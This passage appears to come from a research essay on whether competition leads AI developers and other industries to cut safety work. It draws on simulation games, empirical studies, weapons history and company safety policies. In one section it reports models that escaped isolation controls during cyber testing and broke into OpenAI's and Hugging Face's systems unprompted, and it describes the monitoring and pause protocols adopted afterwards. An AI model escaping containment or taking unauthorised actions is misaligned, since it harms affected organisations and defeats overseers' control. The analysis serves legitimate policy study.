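Role-play can include alliances, secrecy and government action, which games with only two moves leave out. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew lessons from 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising. The sessions took place between September 2020 and July 2024 and totaled almost 200 hours. Teams play governments, such as those of the United States and China, and companies, such as Google, Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to develop AI that would radically transform the world.

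An independent party questioned the game's three senior facilitators about what they had seen, and the researchers grouped the answers into themes. The results are therefore the facilitators' recollections, not measurements of how often each team cut its safety work.

The facilitators recalled that the technology companies usually ended up racing each other. The companies stressed safety when talking to governments but often gave it a low priority internally. Agreements to slow down and focus on safety were hard to reach, and usually came about only when a government nationalised companies or partnered with them. Even then, trust was hard to establish and deception was common. In most games, someone used espionage to steal an AI model or the secrets of how it worked.

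The deterrent in Fudenberg and Koh's model works only if rivals notice soon enough when a firm speeds up, so hiding safety cuts weakens it. Concealment may also lead honest teams to suspect cuts that nobody has made.

Several teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, that would raise the loser's share of safety and strengthen the incentive to free-ride. Some losing blocs used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system. The facilitators came to believe that agreements guaranteeing the independence of both democratic and non-democratic governments were critical to a good outcome. Such guarantees would lower enmity by making a rival's success less threatening.

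The role-play offers little evidence about why companies neglected safety. They might have been copying rivals, rushing to win or leaving safety work to others, and the facilitators' summary does not distinguish between these motives. The game's designers also built it around a race and wanted to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, so the design partly explains why a race occurred.

The facilitators came to think it unlikely that laboratories and states would all contribute equally to safety, and they saw a critical role for coordination on safety research. They thought a few actors with enough resources and understanding could do much to reduce the danger by adding to a shared stock of technical safety work.

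## Evidence from science, industry and past weapons programmes

To see how competition affects care, researchers have scored thousands of pieces of work in structural biology, vehicle inspection and credit rating, and compared their quality under strong and weak competition. In each field it matters who suffers when the work is poor. If one competitor's carelessness cannot harm the others, it cannot make their precautions futile, as it could for the airlines in Kunreuther and Heal's model, though competitors may still cut corners for a different reason.

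### Protein structures

Structural biologists race to be the first to publish a protein's three-dimensional shape. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found that teams that lost these races received 21 per cent fewer citations and were less likely to publish in a top journal.

In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) asked whether this competition lowers the quality of the work. They studied 20,434 structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public repository, keeping only the first structure deposited for each protein. The data bank has objective quality scores for every structure, such as how fine a detail the experimental data can resolve, and the dates when researchers collected their data and deposited the result.

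Hill and Stein could not observe how much competition each team expected, so they compared proteins of differing importance. They measured importance by predicting how many citations a protein's structure would attract, using facts that scientists would know in advance, such as the organism the protein comes from and the number of earlier papers about it. Proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were about 60 per cent more likely than those at the 10th to have several teams racing to solve them. Researchers finished the structures of these more important proteins about two and a half months sooner, and the quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

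Controlling for the size and complexity of the structure reduced the gap in quality between important and unimportant proteins by only about 10 per cent, so difficulty seems to explain little of it. Hill and Stein also found that the same researcher did worse work on important proteins than on unimportant ones, which suggests that the gap doesn't arise just because careless researchers choose important proteins.

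Their main check is a comparison with researchers who have less reason to race. Structural-genomics groups receive public money to solve a wide variety of proteins and share the results. They publish papers on only 19 per cent of their structures, compared with 83 per cent for other researchers. If important proteins are harder to solve, both kinds of researcher should do worse on them. If the researchers who race show a larger decline, the difference is the effect of competition.

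| | Extra time spent on important proteins | Quality of important proteins (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Structural-genomics groups | About 2 months more | 0.26 lower |
| Other researchers | About 2.5 months less | 0.65 lower |
| Difference | More than 4 months | About 0.4 |

The comparison assumes that any hidden difficulty affects both kinds of researcher equally. Hill and Stein considered 0.4 a conservative estimate because structural-genomics groups may also feel some pressure to publish first. The two kinds of researcher produced work of similar quality on unimportant proteins, where there is little competition.

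Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with scientists from several fields, randomly varying how much competition a project seemed to face. The scientists' answers suggested that they would work faster and do fewer quality checks when they believed competition was strong.

The harm from a poor structure falls mainly on the scientists who rely on it later and on whoever pays to redo the work. Later teams eventually recovered most of the lost quality, but usually by running a new experiment, which cost about $120,000. Hill and Stein put the total cost since 1971 at between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion. But one team's poor structure does not damage a rival team's work. Teams also usually work in secret, so they respond to the rivals they expect, not to carelessness they have seen. Careful work may be worth less to a team that is likely to lose, as in Armstrong and colleagues' race, but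 the data do not separate this effect from the greater value of speed.

### Vehicle inspections

Many governments license private garages to test vehicle emissions. A garage that fails a car may lose the customer, while most of the harm from a false pass falls on people who breathe the pollution.

Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million emissions tests at 11,423 facilities in New York State between 2007 and 2010. The state fixed the price of a test, so garages could not compete by charging less. The average pass rate was 93 per cent, and each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised it by 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points, equivalent to passing about one in a hundred cars that should have failed. Garages had a reason to be lenient, because drivers whose cars failed were 11 per cent less likely to return the next year.

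Areas with many garages might differ from other areas in ways that affect test results, so Bennett and colleagues looked for cases in which competition should have no effect. Some facilities tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, and had no customers to lose. They did not become more lenient when more garages were nearby. The rules made it easier to fake a pass for cars built before 2001. Each additional rival raised the pass rate of these cars by about 0.25 points but had almost no effect on newer ones.

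Each nearby rival raised the pass rate by about 0.29 points at a garage in its first year, compared with 0.07 points at an established one. Bennett and colleagues concluded that new entrants led the race to the bottom. Forty per cent of new garages closed within a year, and new garages could not attract customers with a low introductory price.

The effect in New York is small, perhaps because most garages there already faced plenty of competition. Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, studied Chile, where the government decides how many firms may operate in each area and many towns have only one. In 13 local markets, the government allowed another firm to enter. For cars at least ten years old, the researchers compared the same car's results at the same station before and after the new firm entered.

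After a competitor arrived, the pass rate for emissions tests at established stations rose by about 5 percentage points from 90 per cent, which roughly halved their failure rate. Most of the increase came when a market went from one firm to two. Barahona and colleagues found almost no effect in Santiago, where many firms compete, when they used a method like that of Bennett and colleagues. The 5-point estimate is smaller and less precise without an adjustment for each station's long-term trend.

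Fine-particle pollution rose by about 20 per cent in the markets that a new firm entered. This estimate is uncertain because it rests on only seven markets, and the effect is no longer statistically significant after two years. Stations also became more lenient in safety tests, but the researchers found no increase in road accidents. They suggested that drivers learn of a fault even when the car passes, and later repair it or drive more carefully. Drivers have more reason to respond to bad brakes, which endanger them, than to a dirty exhaust.

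The same paper models why one station's dishonesty encourages another's. In this example, two stations each charge 1 per inspection, and giving false passes costs a station 0.3 per car in expected penalties. The stations split the customers equally if they behave alike, but if only one gives false passes, it gets two thirds of them, and the rest go to the honest station to avoid the queue at the other. The table shows one station's profit.

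| | Rival is honest | Rival gives false passes |
|---|---|---|
| Station is honest | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Station gives false passes | 0.47 | 0.35 |

Each station does best by matching the other, although both earn more when both are honest. This is shirking in response to a rival, but it does not depend on any shared harm. The rival's false passes take customers from the honest station without making its tests any less useful for keeping the air clean.

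With more than two firms, the choices can become strategic substitutes. If many rivals already give false passes, a firm that joins them gains few extra customers, so it may do better to stay honest and avoid the penalties.

The Chilean stations became more lenient about six months before the new competitor opened. The new station had not yet given any false passes for them to match, so at first they must have been responding to the prospect of competition.

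Carmakers also appear to cheat more on emissions when competition is fierce, according to a study described in Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat*. There too, the public breathes most of the extra pollution.

### Credit ratings

Companies that issue bonds pay agencies to rate their risk of default, and they want high ratings even when investors want accurate ones. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied what happened when a third agency, Fitch, challenged the dominant two, Moody's and Standard & Poor's. In the median industry, Fitch's share of ratings grew from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Because its share grew faster in some industries than in others, Becker and Milbourn could allow for lasting differences between industries and for changes that affected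 every industry in the same year.

As Fitch gained share in an industry, the two older agencies gave higher ratings there, and their ratings became less closely related to the interest rates that investors demanded and worse at predicting default. When Fitch's share was low, companies that Standard & Poor's rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safer, "investment grade" companies. The ratio was only 2.2 when Fitch's share was high.

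Figures from companies' accounts predicted default just as well in the industries where Fitch grew fastest as in others, so Becker and Milbourn doubted that harder-to-predict defaults were the explanation.

They suggested instead that competition had reduced the value of a good reputation. Defaults are rare and may come years after a rating, so an agency has little reason to be accurate except to protect its future business. If rivals will take some of that business anyway, accuracy is worth less. The return on careful work falls here, as it does in Emery-Xu and colleagues' claim, but it falls because the agency has another competitor, however accurate that competitor is. Investors bear most of the losses from an inaccurate rating.

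The finding is also in dispute. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. Results for government debt are mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers 2000 to 2016, found that ratings from Moody's and Standard & Poor's were higher after Fitch gained share, but lower after another agency, DBRS, did.

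Competition can also improve quality. Becker and Milbourn cite a study by Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips, which found that ratings of insurance companies became more informative after a second rating agency entered a market that had only one. They also cite evidence that competition has good effects among stock analysts. Analysts are paid indirectly by the investors who use their forecasts, and everyone soon finds out whether a forecast was right.

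These examples concern accuracy, not safety. Health care is a closer case because patients have a strong interest in their own safety. Bennett and colleagues, citing work by Gaynor, say that competing providers risk losing customers if health outcomes are poor. Competition is more likely to encourage care when customers want it and can recognise it than when the harm falls on other people or takes years to appear.

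### Weapons programmes

An accident in a weapons programme can harm the competitors themselves. Emery-Xu and colleagues used several historical races to illustrate their model's predictions about what rivals know of each other and how decisive a race is, but did not present them as tests of their claim about shirking.

**The atomic bomb.** The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, which would have killed everyone, whichever country caused it. He privately urged the US government to delay for more calculations and tests. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the decision to press ahead partly to uncertainty about Germany's progress. Albert Einstein later wrote that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

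Participants in the race also became less cautious as success looked more certain. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942, the US government could forecast how long the work would take. It greatly increased its spending, while scientists concealed their results and went ahead without checking some necessary calculations. This fits the model's prediction that decisive races are more dangerous.

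The evidence would show shirking in response only if American scientists had learned that Germany was neglecting precautions and then concluded that their own precautions would achieve less. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe nothing of this kind. They also cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the project continued to take unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war, so even fear of German progress cannot fully explain those risks.

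In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead and might have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. The United States rushed to build its own. By 1961, it had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had only four, yet by 1965 it had more than 1,000. Both countries would have suffered in a nuclear war, but the United States was responding to how many missiles it thought the Soviet Union had, not to how safely the Soviets were developing them.

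**The space race.** President Eisenhower gave little priority to the speed of the US satellite programme until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The United States then hurried to launch its first satellite, and did so about four months later. The visible Soviet success explains the haste, and a failed launch mainly harmed the country that attempted it. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the overall risk was probably lower than in many other technology races.

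South Africa began developing nuclear weapons in secret in 1971. It had assembled its first by 1979 and built five more by 1990. The United States was suspicious enough to stop exporting nuclear fuel to it, but the programme did not set off a race, because rivals did not know how far it had advanced. The case suggests that countries rush less when they cannot see a rival's progress. It offers little evidence about safety cuts, which rivals could not see either.

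Emery-Xu and colleagues report that Soviet biological weapons scientists, like those of the Manhattan Project, said that fear of a rival catching up had led them to put performance ahead of safety. An anthrax outbreak from a Soviet weapons laboratory killed people in Sverdlovsk. A more contagious disease could have reached the rival country too, but the Soviet scientists again cited American progress, not American carelessness, as their reason.

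## What AI developers' policies and statements show

Weapons scientists explained their haste by pointing to a rival's progress. AI developers have also written about a rival's carelessness in their safety policies, which set out what they will do before releasing a powerful model. Twelve companies published or updated such policies in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Most of these policies are voluntary, so a company can usually change its own when it wants to.

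The policies show which arguments companies are willing to defend in public. A company might argue that careless rivals make its own precautions less useful, as Emery-Xu and colleagues claim, or that caution would leave it too far behind. Stated reasons are weaker evidence than conduct, because a company that wanted to move faster for profit could also blame its rivals.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

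OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, meaning an event that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks whether models can help make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or speed up AI research. Models with "High" capability need safeguards before release, and those with "Critical" capability also need them during development.

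In a passage headed "Marginal risk", OpenAI considers a rival that develops or releases such a model without comparable safeguards. It says this could make severe harm much more likely overall and "limit the degree to which we can reduce risk". In other words, a rival's neglect would lower the return on OpenAI's own safety work. The passage does not mention losing customers or falling behind.

Misuse is the clearest case of a rival's cuts lowering the return on a developer's own safety spending. Suppose 100 people want an AI model's help with a biological attack, and OpenAI's safeguards would stop 90 of them. If no other model could help, the safeguards prevent 90 attempts. If a rival releases an equally capable model without safeguards, and 80 of the 90 turn to it, OpenAI's safeguards prevent only 10. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, a rival's cut lowers the return on safety by making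 the rival more likely to win, but here the return falls even if the rival is no more likely to win.

The argument is weaker for accidents, which the framework also covers because misaligned models might cause severe harm without anyone asking them to. If a rival's model could escape control, an escape by OpenAI's model would usually add to the danger. OpenAI's safeguards against an escape would lose much of their value only if a disaster caused by the rival's model left little else to protect. The clause applies to both accidents and deliberate misuse without distinguishing them.

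OpenAI may loosen its requirements only after it has rigorously confirmed what the rival has done. It must also meet three conditions:

- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support this.

When OpenAI announced the framework, it summarised the clause in a sentence ending "we may adjust our requirements" and gave the conditions in the next sentence. Fortune (2025) reported that the first sentence drew criticism, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats from advanced AI.

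OpenAI's clause lets a company lower its safeguards in response to a careless rival but requires it to keep them above the rival's level, which limits how far a cut can spread. In the ratchet that Armstrong and colleagues described, safety keeps falling because one team is always willing to undercut the other. If every company followed OpenAI's rule, none would answer a cut with a deeper one. Safeguards could still fall almost to the level of the first company that abandoned them, which might be very low.

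The overall-risk condition becomes easier to meet as more companies become careless. In the misuse example, OpenAI would add 10 attempts by dropping its safeguards after one rival had done so, but it might add almost none if several rivals already offered unguarded models. Each company could then truthfully say that its own cut made little difference, even though together they had removed nearly all the protection. The tipping example with five laboratories is similar, since each laboratory that stopped taking care made care less valuable for the rest.

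OpenAI also considers rivals' safeguards in its ordinary release decisions. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. It considers, among other things, the risk that other companies' models already pose, including any public evidence of how well those companies protect them. The framework does not specify whether a higher existing risk should make the committee stricter or more lenient.

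The clause dates from April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks from advanced AI. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a revision was under way. On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as its first model with Critical capability, in cybersecurity. The announcement, *Path to Astra*, still linked to the 2025 version, in which OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached this level.

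### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic released the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2026). According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, Anthropic originally defined levels of capability and the protections that each would require. It committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level.

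Even in early versions of the policy, Anthropic warned that it might withdraw key commitments if other developers did not keep to similar ones. It withdrew its unilateral promise to pause in Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. The policy instead separates recommendations for the whole industry from Anthropic's own plans, which consist mainly of a roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, keeps this structure and has an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors".

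GovAI explained that Anthropic's main justification was a collective action problem, since the risk of catastrophe depends on what all the leading developers do. In the policy, which PC Gamer quoted, Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the world might become less safe because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic added that responsible developers would also lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments had not seemed to make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

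In the quoted passage, Anthropic argued that a pause would hand the lead to someone more dangerous. It was mainly describing the harm of losing ground, which it said was so great because rivals were careless. PC Gamer instead took the passage to mean that it was futile to be the only company explicitly committed to safety, which would imply that the return on Anthropic's own precautions had fallen close to zero.

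Emery-Xu and colleagues' model can represent a developer with this motive by setting enmity at zero, so that the developer does not mind who succeeds as long as no disaster follows. If only the winner's safety counts, decisiveness is 5, and two such developers are equally capable, both start at full safety. Neither has any reason to hurry, because the rival's success would be just as good as its own.

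If one developer then cuts its safety to 0.5, the careful developer will probably lose, so its return on safety falls from 0.50 to 0.08. Its loss from going slowly rises from zero to 0.18, because a rival's victory has become dangerous. Its best response is to cut its own safety to about 0.76. Anthropic's argument therefore holds under these assumptions, even for a developer that cares only about avoiding disaster.

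However, by cutting its safety to 0.76, the careful developer raises the chance of a safe outcome only from 54 to 56 per cent. If the loser's safety counted as much as the winner's, the careful developer would do best to stay at full safety, because the danger would be the same whoever won. Anthropic's case for staying near the front therefore depends on whether the leading system creates most of the danger.

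The earlier example of two equal rivals showed that a promise to be careful also influences rivals most when the winner's safety matters most. A believable promise of greater care would therefore do the most good under the same conditions that favour Anthropic's argument against a one-sided pause. Whether a pause is worthwhile depends on how far the developer would fall behind and whether rivals would follow.

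Anthropic's point about safety research differs because, if rivals neglect research that everyone can use, each additional discovery may become more valuable, as under the sum rule. A developer that needs the newest models for this research would then have a reason both to spend more on it and not to pause. It could therefore weaken a promise to stop without cutting its safety investment.

### Other reasons to weaken a commitment

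Companies also drop safety requirements because they change their minds about which dangers matter. In the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI removed persuasion, such as the use of AI to manipulate political views, from the capabilities it tracks. It explained that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions across society. Fortune described the change as a shift from mandatory testing to voluntary consideration. A count of weakened commitments would include it, although OpenAI's stated reasons did not involve careless rivals.

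Commercial pressure can produce the same change. A company that needs revenue benefits from releasing earlier, whether or not its rivals are careful. This pressure may be strong at OpenAI. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026), an article in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, cited reports that some investors were disappointed by OpenAI's growth. The company's revenue rose from $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6.7 billion in the second, while its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was more than $11.5 billion.

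Political expectations may also affect whether companies promise to pause. A company gives up less by making that promise if the law will soon hold its rivals to the same standard. It might withdraw the promise when that prospect fades, even if no rival has changed its behaviour. Governments may also want faster development for their own reasons. In OpenAI's November 2026 statement *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems.

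Kaplan's remark combines several of these explanations, since he mentioned the rapid advance of AI as well as competitors. The faster AI advances, the further behind a developer falls during a pause of any given length, even if every rival keeps its precautions unchanged.

### Safety work that expanded

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI increased its safety work and slowed its own development. The immediate cause was an accident, which OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes. The company had reduced some safeguards to test how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models got past the controls that isolated them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, another AI company, which nobody had told them to attack.

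OpenAI then found early evidence that Astra, which it had not yet released, might have Critical capability in cybersecurity. On 18 August, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

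The company also tightened its controls on research. It required stronger isolation for programs that run code written by its models, and it moved safety research to the new, more secure systems before other work. Automated monitors now had to watch all reinforcement learning and testing in which models at or above a certain capability level used tools. If the monitors detected a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

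Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had shifted resources towards safety. At the time, Anthropic was earning more revenue and investors wanted faster growth. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, players who were behind tended to take more risks, so the shift is not what one would expect from a company worried about falling behind. OpenAI attributed it to the danger of its own models and did not make it conditional on rivals' actions. This fits the finding from laboratory games that people invest more when they can remove the largest single threat to themselves.

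Outsiders have reason to be cautious about this example. Liu reported that some online commentators suspected the pause was marketing, or wondered whether laboratories might use safety to explain disappointing training runs. People outside the company could not easily check these suspicions. Altman also said that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the delay would affect later ones. A two-week pause that leaves the next release on schedule is a much smaller sacrifice than the open-ended pause Anthropic had once promised.

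Anthropic was also more careful in 2026 than its February decision might suggest. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a goal set five days before the new policy took effect. Anthropic wanted an internal method of finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons that would do at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it rewards for finding them. It reached this goal on 6 October, almost three months early.

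On 30 November, Anthropic went further and paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause was voluntary and came nine months after the company dropped its promise to pause. However, pausing releases does not necessarily slow development inside the company. This matters because, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that advances in secret can build a lead before its rivals respond.

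OpenAI's slowdown in August and Anthropic's decision to hold back its models in November may have been separate responses to the same kind of warning, rather than one company matching the other's caution. According to Liu, Anthropic disclosed in July that its own models had broken into outside systems in three safety tests. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that models from both companies had taken unauthorised actions on the internet. Similarly, two companies that cut safety at about the same time may be responding to the same commercial pressure rather than to each other.

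### What spending figures can show

In its August announcement, OpenAI estimated that monitoring, one of its new precautions, adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power used by the activities it monitors. The figure varies widely between kinds of work. It covers only running models, not training them, so it does not mean that a fifth of OpenAI's resources go to safety. If the monitored activities used a tenth of the company's computing power, monitoring would add about 2 per cent to the total.

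A single estimate for one precaution cannot show how one company responds to another. A test would need comparable figures from at least two companies over several years, with a clear date on which one of them cut its safety work for reasons unrelated to the other. Researchers could then see whether the other company's spending changed. They would also have to separate a response to the cut from a response to the rival's faster progress, which is difficult because the same decision often reduces safety work and speeds up progress.

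Companies would also need to agree on what counts as safety spending. Secure computer systems protect the public from escaped models, but they also protect trade secrets. Training a model to follow instructions reduces some dangers and makes the product more useful. A company could report a large increase in safety spending by changing its definition to include work it already does.

Theoretical models do not fill this gap. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* assumes that 5 per cent of computing power goes to safety research, but does not base this figure on measurements from any laboratory.

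### The debate over pacing

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", which Fudenberg and Koh describe as slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions have time to catch up. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support. Over 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government in an open letter to back international work on the tools that pacing would require.

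Kanchwala reported in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman backed safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, but said that pacing did not mean stopping innovation. Altman warned against both concentrating power over AI in a few hands and losing control of powerful systems. These two concerns can conflict, because a small group of companies might find it easier to agree on a slower pace than a large one.

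OpenAI has since argued that restraint by one company is not enough. In a policy statement, it said it would slow development when necessary, but that "technical work inside individual labs will not be enough", and called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. In its cybersecurity proposals, OpenAI said that the pacing of AI development should combine collective action by the leading laboratories with government measures that change their incentives and help them monitor one another.

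OpenAI's statement of 30 November proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each threshold, though the proposal does not define the first one. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary of the proposal, OpenAI argued that a laboratory holding back alone can fall behind its rivals, and described its own pause as a competitive disadvantage.

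That argument is about the competitive disadvantage of being cautious, whereas OpenAI's 2025 clause about rivals is about what caution can achieve. The company has therefore used both parts of the theory on different occasions. The two problems call for different remedies. A common limit on speed would reduce the competitive disadvantage, but it would not stop a malicious user from choosing the least guarded model. Preventing that would require comparable safeguards at every company offering a sufficiently capable model.

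In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published the same day as OpenAI's statement, Amodei argued that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI. For example, whether someone can misuse a model depends on its developer's safeguards and testing. This is hard to reconcile with the view that one company's care is pointless while others race, although it is consistent with wanting rivals to be careful too.

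*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Amodei's five proposed principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators with access like that of employees, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the frontier more generally. Mowshowitz complained that Amodei asserted, without arguing for it, that AI would turn out well if everyone did their jobs. Anthropic is also preparing a policy proposal on the speed of development. According to *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026), the company thinks rules against releasing dangerous models may need to be combined with measures on the pace of research.

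A rule that binds everyone would help the companies in either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, so their calls for common rules do not show which game they think they are in. Voluntary restraint is better evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic each held back alone for a time, which a company in a strict prisoner's dilemma would do only if it gained something else, such as a better reputation or protection from lawsuits.

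Leading companies might support pacing for commercial reasons, even if they were not worried about rivals' safety. Fudenberg and Koh cite warnings by Doctorow and Horowitz that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. A rule that slows everyone tends to keep the leaders ahead, and the fixed cost of an audit is a heavier burden for a small company than for a large one.

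The criticism leaves open whether pacing would reduce risk. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, fewer competitors can make an industry safer, so a rule could both enrich the leading firms and lower the danger. But the criticism does weaken the companies' statements as evidence, because a chief executive could say the same things out of fear of a catastrophe or to gain protection from new competitors.

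### The White House accord

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. As *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* explains, they committed to four layers of safety controls and audits. The accord sets no penalties and no limit on how fast the companies may develop AI, so Gan did not expect it to slow the race.

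An agreement without penalties can still change behaviour if companies are willing to be careful as long as their rivals are. These companies need to be confident enough that their rivals will be careful, as in Askell and colleagues' condition, and credible audits could give them that confidence without changing any payoffs. Audits would not change the behaviour of a company that gains by being careless even when it is certain that its rivals are careful.

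All six signatories are American, so the accord offers no assurance about Chinese developers. If a developer outside the accord released an equally capable model without safeguards, malicious users could switch to it, however well the signatories protected their own models.

Audits could also reveal that a signatory has cut its safeguards. OpenAI's clause allows the company to loosen its own requirements only after rigorously confirming that a rival lacks comparable protections, and an audit might provide that confirmation. It could instead show that a suspected cut never happened.
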